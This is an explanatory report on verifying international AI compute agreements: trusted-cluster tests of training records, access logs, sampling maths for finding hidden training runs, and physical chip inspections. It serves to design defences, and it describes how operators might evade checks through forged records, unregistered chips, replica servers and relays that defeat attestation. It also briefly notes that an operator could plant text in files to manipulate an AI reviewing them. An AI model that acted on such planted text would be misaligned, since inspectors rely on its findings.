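Suppose the operator declares that 3,900 chips spent the round answering customers' questions, but their daily totals stay close to the maximum even at weekends. The inspector asks for the chips' minute-by-minute counters, which come to about 11 GB. These show no drop in activity at night, so the inspector asks for a test of whether two snapshots of the same chip, taken days apart, contain identical weights. The test doesn't reveal either snapshot to the inspector. If the weights match, the chip was probably not training and the operator's account is likely to be true.

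Some confidential tests must be selected at random. An operator that forged its records carefully would make sure the totals added up, so it would never be tested if only discrepancies led to tests.

Software could do most of the reading. Scher describes automated reviews in which an AI system examines an organization's code and documents and passes on only findings that matter for compliance. People would step in only when necessary. The inspector would have to be sure that the system had received the right files and that the operator had not planted text in them to manipulate it.

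An operator's own engineers may be better than any software at spotting a false record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting them read the parts of the operator's declarations that relate to their work. Representatives of both sides would supervise without seeing the screen. This would protect the operator's secrets from the inspector and make it harder for the operator to intimidate its staff. The inspector could take away only a hash of the files, to confirm that the operator had submitted the same ones elsewhere.

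### How the trusted cluster works

Confidential tests need a computer that the inspector trusts to give correct answers and the operator trusts to keep its secrets. Cryptographers have an alternative in principle, called a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. Shavit considers it too inefficient for long stretches of training on models with billions of weights, and proposes a small, isolated cluster of AI chips instead. A test would go like this:

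1. The operator reports its chips' snapshot hashes, along with hashes of the matching transcripts' settings, checkpoints and training data. It may also have to disclose how much the weights changed between checkpoints, which helps the inspector decide where to look.
2. The inspector chooses which segments of training to test and which data to sample. It knows the hashes of these files but not their contents.
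3. The inspector gives the hashes to the cluster, and the operator supplies the files. The cluster hashes the files and confirms that they match.
4. Starting from a checkpoint, the cluster repeats the training steps that led to the snapshot. It then checks that the relevant slice of the resulting weights is close enough to the snapshot.
5. The cluster reports "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.
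6. If the transcript passes, the cluster can run further programs to check whether the training followed the rules, for example by testing the finished model for dangerous abilities.

Shavit suggests building one cluster for each type of AI chip to avoid compatibility problems. A neutral party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together. The cluster should have no permanent storage, so that no files remain on it after a test.

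*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the work of securing the cluster between the inspector and the operator. The inspector provides the chips and guards them against tampering. The operator controls the room around them, blocks outside connections, searches people for storage devices when they leave, and makes sure screens show only what they should. The operator may also need to shield the room against radio signals. Someone could still bribe a guard, but the operator already faces that risk in its own data centers.

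The cluster does not need to be very large. If a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP has 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating the training between two consecutive checkpoints takes $10^{22}$ FLOP. A cluster of 256 H100s could do this in about 11 hours at full speed. The chips would cost about $6.4 million and have enough combined memory for a 10 TB checkpoint.

An inspector who chooses the tests can learn secrets even if the only answers are "passed" and "failed". For example, a test might pass only if a certain training setting is above 0.001, and a series of such tests would reveal its exact value. The operator could prevent this by reading each test program before it runs. But Shavit wants inspectors to keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with its detection methods, so that operators can't design forgeries to pass them.

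As a compromise, the operator could submit its hashes before seeing the test. It could then no longer change the transcript, but it would recognize the test if it were used again. The two sides could also limit the number of answers. A thousand answers contain at most 125 bytes, a tiny fraction of an 80 GB snapshot. But 125 bytes is enough to describe several valuable training settings, so a limit protects the model better than the methods used to train it.

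### Keeping a log of access

The draft treaty requires a log of the body's access to training data, in detail that depends on how sensitive the data is. Each entry should record who asked for a file, who approved the request, which program ran on it and what information came out. If a secret later leaks, investigators can see who had access to it. The log can also expose misuse that no single request would reveal, such as an official repeatedly opening one company's files and ignoring its competitors'.

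The people whose actions are in the log must not be able to edit it. Both sides could keep signed copies, with the entries chained by hashes so that any deletion can be detected. Deletions and uses of a key share also need entries.

The operator should eventually see the log of who has read its records, but seeing it immediately could warn the operator about an investigation. A delay of one or two rounds would give the inspector time to collect the relevant hashes and impose a hold. An independent official could read the log during the delay and stop obvious abuse.

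### What happens when someone refuses

Within one country, an operator's refusal to produce a snapshot is a familiar legal problem. The regulator can order the operator to produce it, and an operator that still refuses can challenge the order in court or face civil or criminal penalties. Scher considers a duty to keep records and disclose them on request easier to accept than full-time auditors inside a company, but says it gives weaker evidence. Hashes signed by the chips would strengthen that evidence, because the regulator could ask for a particular file that it knew had existed.

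A treaty has no police force to collect the records. Shavit acknowledges that the scheme depends on the operator's continuing consent, but says that refusing would suggest guilt, as when a company turns away its financial auditors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that a treaty could make non-cooperation itself a violation. The inspector would then not have to prove that a forbidden training run took place.

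Countries can also have honest reasons to refuse, such as protecting military secrets. The draft treaty allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Governments may not sign without this, but it also makes those sites the obvious place to hide a forbidden run.

A company with data centers in several countries may face contradictory orders. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a US cloud company controls, even if it is stored abroad. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. Under a treaty, each country would need to change its own laws so that operators could legally hand over the agreed records. The draft treaty's commentary cites as a precedent the 1998 US law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies.

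The draft allows challenge inspections for suspected violations. A country must open the site within 24 hours and can face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, yet Scher notes that no country has ever requested one. Scher also suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted in advance. This seems better than the consensus rule, because the country consents before anyone suspects it of a violation.

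If a country still refuses, the draft's rule on switching off unverified chips would apply. Switching off only the 3,900 suspicious chips would waste about $89,000 of their working life a day, a loss that a government hiding an important training run would gladly accept. Switching off all 100,000 would waste $2.3 million a day and stop the operator's legitimate business as well, so threatening the whole fleet would be much more persuasive. If a country keeps violating the draft's terms, other countries could also impose sanctions or disable its chips themselves.

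## How many chips must an inspector check to find a large training run?

For the operator with 100,000 H100s, an inspector who checks 63 randomly chosen chips each round has a 90% chance of finding a hidden run of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

### Deriving the sample size

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | Chips in the fleet | 100,000 |
| $a$ | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ |
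| $H$ | FLOP in the part of the run that leaves evidence | $10^{25}$ |
| $T$ | Days the operator spends on that part | 30 or more |
| $f$ | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| $T_m$ | Days in an inspection round | 30 |
| $p$ | Chance of finding the run that the inspector wants | 0.9 |
| $s$ | Chips the inspector checks per round | To be found |

One chip performs at most $aT$ FLOP in $T$ days, so the operator needs at least $H/(aT)$ chips. If the inspector picks a chip at random from the fleet, the chance that it took part in the run is at least $H/(aTC)$.

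The chip is useful as evidence only if it took a snapshot. Suppose a round is divided into $N$ very short intervals, each with a chance $fT_m/N$ of a snapshot. The chance of no snapshot in the whole round is $(1 - fT_m/N)^N$, which approaches $e^{-fT_m}$ as the intervals get shorter. A chip that worked on the run for a full round therefore has at least one snapshot from the run with probability $1 - e^{-fT_m}$, or 95% in the worked example.

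Multiplying the two gives the chance that one random chip provides evidence:

$$q = \frac{H}{aTC}\left(1 - e^{-fT_m}\right).$$

The inspector misses the run in one round with probability $(1-q)^s$. A run of $T$ days lasts for $T/T_m$ rounds, so the chance of missing it every time is $(1-q)^{sT/T_m}$. The inspector wants this to be at most $1-p$. Taking logarithms, and remembering that both are negative, gives

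$$s \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)} \cdot \frac{T_m}{T}.$$

Shavit uses the same formula, although the derivation in the paper's appendix has some slips, including a reversed inequality. For long runs, the formula slightly overestimates how many chips an inspector must check, because after the first round the chips also hold hashes from earlier rounds.

When $q$ is small, $-\ln(1-q)$ is almost equal to $q$, and the length of the run cancels out:

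$$s \approx \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{1 - e^{-fT_m}} \cdot \frac{aCT_m}{H}.$$

The last fraction is the fleet's total capacity in one round divided by the size of the run. For 90% detection, the factor in front of it is 2.42. The fleet can perform $2.59 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP per round, so a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP requires $2.42 \times 25.9 = 62.8$ checks. This shortcut never underestimates the sample needed, because $-\ln(1-q)$ is always larger than $q$.

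| Chance of finding the run | Checks per round for $10^{25}$ FLOP | Checks per round for $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63 | 7 |
| 95% | 82 | 9 |
| 99% | 126 | 13 |

For a 30-day run, the inspector has a 90% chance of finding it at the first inspection after it ends. If the chips keep their hashes for life, later rounds can also find the run, so the total chance rises to 99% after two rounds and 99.9% after three. An inspector who can take three rounds to reach a 90% chance needs only 21 checks per round.

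Less frequent snapshots require a larger sample, but the increase is small at first. The inspector needs 95 checks per round if snapshots are taken every 30 days instead of every 10, and 231 if they are taken every 100 days.

These figures also assume that the operator uses every chip at full speed. If training reaches only 40% of that speed, the run takes two and a half times as many chip-days, and 26 checks are enough. An inspector shouldn't count on this, since a careful operator might exceed 40%.

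### Shavit's table

Shavit applies the formula to several past and projected models. These are the results for an operator with 100,000 H100s and a 90% chance of detection:

| Model | Training FLOP | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ | 24,300 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | $2.56 \times 10^{24}$ | 2,980 |
| Projected model with 280 billion weights | $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 771 |
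| Projected model with 1 trillion weights | $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ | 60 |

The last row is easy to reproduce. The run takes $1.27 \times 10^{26} / (8.64 \times 10^{19})$, or about 1.47 million chip-days. Spread over a year, that is 4,027 chips, or 4.03% of the fleet. Multiplying by 0.95 gives $q = 0.0383$, and

$$\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1 - 0.0383)} = 59.01,$$

which rounds up to 60 checks over the year. This is 4.9 per 30-day round, so five in practice.

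The table's caption gives $T = 30$ days, but the formula produces the table's numbers only if each inspection round lasts 30 days and the run lasts 365 days. A 30-day run of this size would occupy 49% of the fleet, and the formula would give about 45 checks a year.

The length of the run has little effect on the number of checks per round. If the operator finishes in 90 days, it needs 16,332 chips, and the formula gives 4.6 checks per round instead of 4.9. The inspector would check five chips in either case, which is useful because the length of a hidden run isn't known in advance.

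The size of the run matters far more. An inspector would have to check nearly a quarter of the fleet every year to find a run as small as GPT-3. Sampling therefore works well only when the limit on run size is high.

### Runs just over the limit

Snapshots from before a run reaches the limit don't prove a violation, because the operator can explain them with a genuine transcript that ends early. For such runs, $H$ counts only the FLOP above the limit, so Shavit's guarantee starts at twice the limit. With 63 checks per round and a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the chance of detection changes with the size of the run as follows:

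| Size of run | Chance of finding evidence |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times the limit | 21% |
| 1.5 times the limit | 68% |
| Twice the limit | 90% |
| Three times the limit | 99% |

Shavit thinks missing the smaller violations may not matter much, because a model's prediction errors fall slowly as training compute grows. That seems reasonable if the limit is a rough guess about where danger begins, as current limits are. But a country that had agreed to stop at the limit would resent a rival that went 50% over it.

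With the target set at half the limit, 126 checks per round would give a 90% chance of catching a run that only just reached the limit. If the rules treat any run without an honest transcript as a violation, every snapshot from a hidden run counts, so 63 checks would give the same chance.

To stop a run before it finishes, an inspector can aim to detect it at a fraction of its full size. Aiming to detect a run at a quarter of the limit takes about 252 checks per round, spread over the month.

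### Using fewer chips, or more

An operator gains little by training on fewer chips for longer to avoid detection. Each check is less likely to hit one of the chips, but the run goes through more rounds of inspection. With 62 checks per round, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP on 3,900 chips for 30 days has a 90.1% chance of detection. Doing the same training on 320 chips over a year lowers that to 89.7%. Shavit finds that even making a run 100 times longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%.

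Long delays are a disadvantage in a field that moves this fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, says in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* that runs of more than a year are unlikely under current conditions.

The operator could instead train on many chips for a short time and hope that most of them never take a snapshot. If it used 38,600 chips for three days, only 26% of them would have one, but that is still about 10,000 chips with evidence, compared with about 3,700 in the 30-day run. The chance of detection with 62 checks would rise to 99.8%. Both runs produce about 11,600 snapshots, because the total depends only on the number of chip-days, and spreading the snapshots over more chips makes them easier to find. An evader does better when several snapshots fall on the same chip, but gains very little from this.

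### How many inspectors would the world need?

Shavit estimated in 2023 that 232 inspectors could monitor every AI chip on earth for training runs of about $10^{25}$ FLOP. The estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, to allow for some years of growth. The formula then gives about 232,000 checks a year. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 a year, or about four per working day, especially if operators bring the chips to a central location. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

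The world has already passed that stock of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, puts the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Epoch AI also finds that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, it would reach around 50 million by the end of 2026. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports an Epoch estimate from the summer that some 60 very large sites have the power of 12 million H100s, about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a similar total of about 44 million, although some of the sites are still under construction.

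Chips also train faster than Shavit assumed, because developers now use less precise numbers. Shavit's speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second is the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives $1.979 \times 10^{15}$ with 8-bit numbers, and its *AI Chip Sales* notes that the major labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training. An operator that does so needs about half as many chips for the same run, so the inspector has to check about twice as many to find the run.

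With 44 million H100-equivalents and 1,000 checks per inspector per year, the world would need roughly this many inspectors:

| Size of run to find | Training in 16-bit | Training in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 336 | 665 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 34 | 67 |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 7 | 13 |

Even 665 inspectors would be a modest expense for an industry of this size. But the number needed grows in proportion to the world's computing power. If the limit stays at $10^{25}$ FLOP and that power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, about 2,200 inspectors would be needed a year later. Growth may be slowing a little, since Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

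Whether the limit can also rise depends on how much computing dangerous models need. The last row of the table is about the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest known to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the limit rose that fast, fewer inspectors would be needed.

Recent evidence points the other way. Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer, is quoted in a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*) as stating that the company's frontier models mostly used no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and often considerably less, including the reinforcement learning after the main training. A reply to the post points out that the statement covers only most of this year's Claude models,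 so the largest may have used more. Still, a limit of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would have missed most of them. A limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP would miss many too, and under Shavit's guarantee it would reliably catch only runs of twice that size.

backslashN considers this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. For the sampling itself, the news is not so bad, because a limit ten times lower needs ten times as many inspectors, and several hundred is still feasible. Lower limits do much more damage to the registry, since a smaller run needs fewer hidden chips.

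### Faster chips and larger fleets

The number of checks depends on a fleet's total computing power, not its number of chips. The newest chips are considerably faster than the H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the roughly 800,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 have the computing power of 2 million H100s, so each TPU equals about 2.5 H100s. Some companies also have far more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025.

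| Fleet | Checks per round for $10^{25}$ FLOP | Checks per round for $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, 16-bit | 63 | 7 |
| 100,000 H100s, 8-bit | 125 | 13 |
| 100,000 chips 2.5 times as fast, 8-bit | 311 | 32 |
| 2 million H100-equivalents, 8-bit | 2,487 | 249 |

In the first row, 63 checks per round come to about 770 a year, so one inspector could do all the operator's checks with time to spare. The largest fleet would need about 30 inspectors at the lower limit and three at the higher one.

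For a given chip and limit, the inspector must sample the same fraction of chips in every fleet, regardless of its size. With H100s training in 16-bit and a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP, that fraction is about one chip in 1,600 each round, whether the operator has 100,000 chips or 10 million.

### Chips missing from the registry

No sample, however large, can include a chip that isn't in the registry. If the operator moved half of a hidden run to unregistered chips, the chance of detection would fall from 90% to 68%. If it moved the whole run, the chance would be zero.

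Nobody has a complete registry of AI chips today. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how large the gap is. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch looks only for large data centers, and the ones in its catalog hold just 15% of the chips.

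A hidden run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in 8-bit would need about 1,950 H100s to finish in 30 days, or 160 to finish in a year. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They conclude that as an agreement's compute limits fall, finding hidden chips is the first part to become unworkable. The arithmetic of sampling supports this conclusion, because an inspector can compensate for a lower limit with more checks but cannot sample chips that nobody has listed.

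Smuggling adds to the problem. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $25,000 each, that would be 120,000 chips.

Regulators could not detect a few thousand missing chips by comparing the registry with sales estimates, because most of the ranges in Epoch AI's sales data span a factor of about two and the totals do not subtract retired chips. The registry therefore has to start with a count at the factory, as Shavit proposes.

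Inspectors can also pick serial numbers from the registry and find those chips, to check that the listed chips exist. They can pick servers in the data center and look up their chips' serial numbers, to check whether the operator has chips that aren't on the list. Neither test would find chips in a building that the inspectors don't know about.

### Who chooses the chips, and when

The formula assumes that every chip has the same chance of selection, so the operator must not be able to predict or influence the draw. The inspector can't just announce a list of "random" serial numbers either, because the operator may suspect that the inspector is targeting its most secret projects. Instead, each side can pick a random number and send the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the sample. Neither side can steer the result, because the hash commits each side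 to its number before it sees the other's.

The operator should submit its list of chips and the hashes of its transcripts before the draw. Otherwise it could prepare good records for only the selected chips.

Exemptions can also let a run escape the sample. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in 30 days needs only 3.9% of the fleet, so exempting 4% of the chips is enough to hide the whole run. Any rule that lets the operator excuse a few percent of the selected chips because it can't produce them creates the same problem.

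*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends inspections at random times and at short notice, to prevent cover-ups. Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests, which require the operator to send back particular chips at short notice. They expect this to be highly effective at showing where chips are, although export officials do not use it yet. Random return requests would also suit log inspections, because the operator would have little time to tamper with the selected chips.

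### When the operator has tampered with the chips

The 95% in the formula is the chance that a chip used in the run has a snapshot, which drops to zero if the operator disables the logging. The inspector then has to notice the tampering, so $d$, the chance of noticing it on one chip, replaces the 95%. The inspector needs 120 checks per round if $d$ is 50%, and 597 if it is 10%.

Checking more chips only helps if the inspector's failures are independent. If the operator has found a way to leave no visible trace or to forge transcripts, it will work on every chip, and more checks won't catch it. When there is money for either more checks or better ones, better ones seem wiser, since even 597 checks take less than one inspector's working year per round.

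Tampering could also happen before the operator receives the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors evaluate chip designs and test a small number of randomly selected finished chips to confirm that they match. A small number can be enough to catch a flaw in the design, because it affects every chip. But if a factory altered only the 3,900 chips meant for a hidden run, the inspector would have to test 59 of the operator's 100,000 chips for a 90% chance of finding an altered one, even with a perfect test.

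If the chips upload their hashes daily, the inspector has all 300,000 from the round and can choose which to test without a visit. A hidden run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would account for 3.9% of the hashes, so testing 59 random snapshots against their transcripts gives a 90% chance of picking at least one from the run. The inspector would still need to examine about as many chips in person as before, in case the operator had made some chips upload false hashes.

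### Runs shared between operators

Several operators could each contribute a few chips to one run. Shavit worries about this mainly in the international case, where a government could force its companies to take part. Epoch AI notes that developers already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across separate clusters, though a run shared between rival companies would be harder to organize and keep secret.

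Suppose ten operators each have 100,000 H100s and supply 386 of them to the same training run for 30 days. An inspector who checks 63 chips at one operator has a 21% chance of finding the run. Checking 63 chips at each of the ten brings the chance back to 90%.

Shavit proposes treating all operators as one large operator and applying the same sampling rate to everyone, including operators too small to complete a forbidden run alone. An operator with 1,000 chips would face about two checks every three months. If the rules exempted small operators, a government could avoid inspection by spreading a run across enough of them.

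### Sampling by server, site or risk

A random sample of 63 chips could be inconvenient to collect, because the chips might be scattered across all of the operator's buildings. Checking every chip in a few servers, or visiting one data center per round, would be easier but would weaken the sample, because training runs use chips in clusters.

If one chip in an eight-chip server took part in a large run, the other seven almost certainly did too, so checking them adds little information. Checking all 64 chips in eight servers gives only a 27% chance of finding the run, and the inspector would need to check 59 servers to reach 90%. However, reading all eight chips in a server means that each chip could take a snapshot as rarely as every 80 days without making the inspector less likely to find one, and training would then stop less often.

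Sites raise the same problem on a larger scale. The table compares several ways to choose about 60 chips, if the operator has ten data centers with 10,000 chips each and trains on 3,900 chips in one of them for 30 days:

| Chips checked in one round | Chance of finding the run |
|---|---|
| 63 from the whole fleet | 90% |
| All 64 chips in eight random servers | 27% |
| 63 at one random data center | 10% |
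| Nine at each of seven random data centers | 69% |
| Six at each of the ten data centers | 94% |

Checking six chips at every site is the best of these designs, and it would do nearly as well as a plain random sample if the operator spread the run evenly over all ten sites. However, it requires ten visits a month, and Grunewald's audit proposal would give this operator about seven. If the hashes stay on the chips, seven visits per round would still find the run with 90% probability by the end of the second round, which seems an acceptable compromise. The inspector should pick the seven sites at random each round, because with a fixed rotation the operator could start its run at whichever site the inspector had just left.

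Inspectors may also want to concentrate on operators or sites that look suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections too costly for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports or cases where cheaper checks have found something odd. This makes sense for smuggling, where a strange address or an unknown buyer is often the first clue. It is riskier when the operator can choose where to train, because an operator that could guess the inspector's priorities would train at another site. If the inspector made 50 of the 63 checks at one suspicious site and the other 13 across the remaining nine, a run at the suspicious site would almost certainly be found, but a run elsewhere would have only a 42% chance of being found.

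Inspectors who suspect a site should therefore add checks there without reducing checks at other sites. They can use the activity counters to help choose the extra chips to check, for example those that ran at a high and steady rate all month. The basic random sample should still ignore the counters, because an operator able to falsify them would make the chips in its hidden run look like the least active in the fleet.

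## What does an inspector do to collect a chip's records?

Nobody has yet carried out this kind of inspection, because no AI chip keeps a tamper-resistant usage log. In Shavit's design, the inspector would mainly check each chip's serial number and log and look for signs of tampering. The inspector would also have to prepare for the visit and protect the evidence afterward. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so the 63 chips in the worked example would take one inspector about 16 working days each round.

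### Before the visit

Before the draw, the operator signs a list of all its chips, with each one's serial number, server and status (in use, spare, under repair or broken). Without a signed list, the operator could wait for the draw and then claim that it had scrapped an incriminating chip the week before. If the operator asks to correct an entry after the draw, the inspector should work from the original list and find out why the operator wants the change.

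Avellar and Grunewald recommend collecting other documents in advance, including a map of the racks, shipping logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. They note that a visit can help even without a reliable list of chips. An inspector may find, for example, that the building is far too small for the number of chips that should be there.

The inspector can announce the date early but should name the chips only on arrival. A hidden run of $10^{25}$ FLOP uses 3.9% of the fleet, so only two or three of the 63 chips in the sample are likely to have taken part. An operator that knew the sample in advance would need to tamper with only those two or three, rather than all 3,900 chips used in the run.

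Once the inspector names the chips, the staff need perhaps an hour to move work off the servers. If they ask for longer, the inspector should stay beside the servers or seal them. If they refuse access, the inspector records the refusal and reports it the same day.

### Replicas with real labels

The inspector then confirms that each chip is the one on the list. Shavit notes that the serial number is often burned into the chip, where both software and people can read it. People often read a sticker on the server instead, a method that failed badly in the Super Micro smuggling case.

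The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) alleges that three people sent servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. To hide the missing servers, they allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the company claimed to store the real ones. Prosecutors say the defendants staged replicas for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and reused some of them for a later Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, a defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers.

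According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment also describes a "friendly" auditor and false leases suggesting that the company had enough data-center space for its purchases. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check credentials because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

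These details come from the indictment and have not been tested at trial. One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager, has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial is set for March 2027 (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. Fortune (2026) reports that the company investigated and then dismissed some employees for breaking its rules.

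Servers in a warehouse are normally switched off, and an inspector who looks only at labels is unlikely to notice a good replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest quickly checking the serial number first, then confirming it through attestation with the chip powered on. The H100 already has the keys needed for attestation, which Ansari says Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture.

The inspector includes a new random number in the attestation request, and the chip signs it along with its statement. This lets the inspector detect a replica, which has no key to sign with, or an old recording, which would contain the wrong number. If a chip won't start, the inspector should check the other chips in the same server and try the chip in a working server before drawing any conclusion.

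An operator could cheat attestation by hiding a radio in a replica that passes the random number to the real chip in another country, which would sign it. Unplugging the network cables removes the easiest route. To detect a hidden link, the inspector can also fill the chip's memory with 80 GB of random data and have the firmware sign a hash of it. A real H100 can receive that much data from its server in about two seconds, but sending it over a hidden 1 Gbit/s link would take nearly 11 minutes.

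### Reading and comparing the log

The hashes are small, so reading them is quick. The chip signs the log together with the value of its monotonic counter and another random number from the inspector. The inspector's computer then checks every signature and confirms that the number of the last record matches the counter. If a check fails, the inspector repeats it with a second device, in case the first is faulty, and then keeps the chip for a closer examination.

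The operator may worry that the inspector's device will steal data or infect its servers. The inspector could bring two identical devices and let the operator choose which one to use. The operator would keep the other and take it apart.

If the chips upload their hashes daily, every hash in the archive should also be on the chip. A hash that is only in the archive suggests that the chip's memory failed or that someone restored an old copy of the log, so the chip should go to a laboratory. If an old hash is only on the chip, the operator may have blocked the upload, and the inspector should look for the same gap in other chips at the site. Two different hashes with the same counter value and valid signatures would be the most serious discovery, because they would mean that somebody has probably stolen the chip's key and that nothing signed with it is reliable any longer.

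About three of the 63 chips will have no new hashes after a 30-day round, because chips take a snapshot every ten days on average and some will have taken none. If ten or more have none, the inspector should suspect a problem with the logging, because that would happen by chance only about once in 950 rounds.

If chips don't upload anything, the inspector can compare their activity counters with bills and power meters. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 3,900 of them at full load use about 2.7 megawatts. If the counters show that those chips were idle but the meter shows the extra power, the operator needs to explain the difference.

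### Looking for tampering

Shavit suggests tamper-evident packaging, which would make an attack on the chip easier to see. An inspector would compare the chip and its board with photographs from the factory and look for broken seals, scratches, or fresh solder around the flash memory. A heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate usually covers the chip, so the inspector would have to remove it to look carefully and then refit it.

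Legitimate repairs leave marks, as tampering does, so the operator should report each repair to the registry when it happens, with photographs. If a mark has no matching repair report, the inspector should take the chip away and examine others from the same cluster, because an operator that disabled the logging for a hidden run would have had to do it on thousands of chips.

Some attacks may be visible only in an X-ray or after cutting the chip open. Destroying one randomly chosen chip per round would cost the operator about $304,000 a year, or 0.01% of what its chips cost. The operator should not know in advance which chip will be chosen.

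### Matching the hashes and sealing the copies

The 63 chips will have about 190 new hashes between them. For each hash, the operator names a training transcript whose hash it submitted before the draw or, if the chip was serving a finished model, that model's weights. The trusted cluster then checks the operator's claims.

Testing every hash could take too long. Each test takes about 11 hours for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, so 190 tests would keep the cluster busy for 87 days. Testing one hash per chip would take about 27 days, which just fits into a round. One test per chip is enough if the hidden run used the chip for the whole round, because any of the chip's new snapshots would then come from that run. Tests of smaller runs or finished models would be much faster.

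If the operator doesn't name a transcript, supplies a file that doesn't match its hash, or fails the test, the inspector asks for snapshots from chips that were working with the suspicious one and orders the operator to stop deleting related files.

At the end of the visit, both sides receive identical copies of the logs, the signed statements, the photographs, and the record of who was present and when. Even with minute-by-minute counters for all 63 chips, the logs come to less than 200 MB. Both sides sign a hash of all this evidence, so if the copies later differ, the one that matches the hash is genuine.

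A chip that leaves the site needs a chain of custody, a continuous record of everyone who has held it. The inspector puts the chip in a container with a numbered seal, photographs the seal, and has each person sign when the container changes hands. If the seal is broken, the log is still valid because a courier can't forge the chip's signature, but any signs of tampering can't be used as evidence because someone could have caused them on the way. The inspector would then have to draw another chip.

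### At the data center, in a laboratory or by courier

An inspector can do all this at the data center or at a neutral laboratory. Shavit expects site visits to be cheaper when several selected chips are in the same building. Operators that don't want inspectors near their machines may prefer to send the chips to a laboratory.

Under the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the export agency picks serial numbers from a registry and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The owner has to use an established courier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS, which makes it harder to ship from a forbidden location unnoticed. A late or damaged chip leads to an investigation or a site visit. The agency could lend the owner a replacement while the chip is away. To limit the cost, the program could start in places with a high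 risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Meeting the deadline is good evidence that most of the chips are in the country. It is weaker evidence for a single chip, because a smuggler could fly one from Shenzhen to Singapore in about four hours. Bringing back dozens on short notice for every round of inspections would be far harder.

Large servers complicate any plan to ship chips. Shavit wrote in 2023 that AI chips generally sit in servers that are easy to remove, but a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg. A technician can take a single chip module off the server's shared board, but the laboratory needs a matching server to power it. An embassy without a matching server could check the chip's label but not read its log. Nvidia's GB200 racks hold 72 chips in one liquid-cooled cabinet of about 1.4 tonnes, and the smallest practical unit to ship is a tray with four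 AI chips and their host processors.

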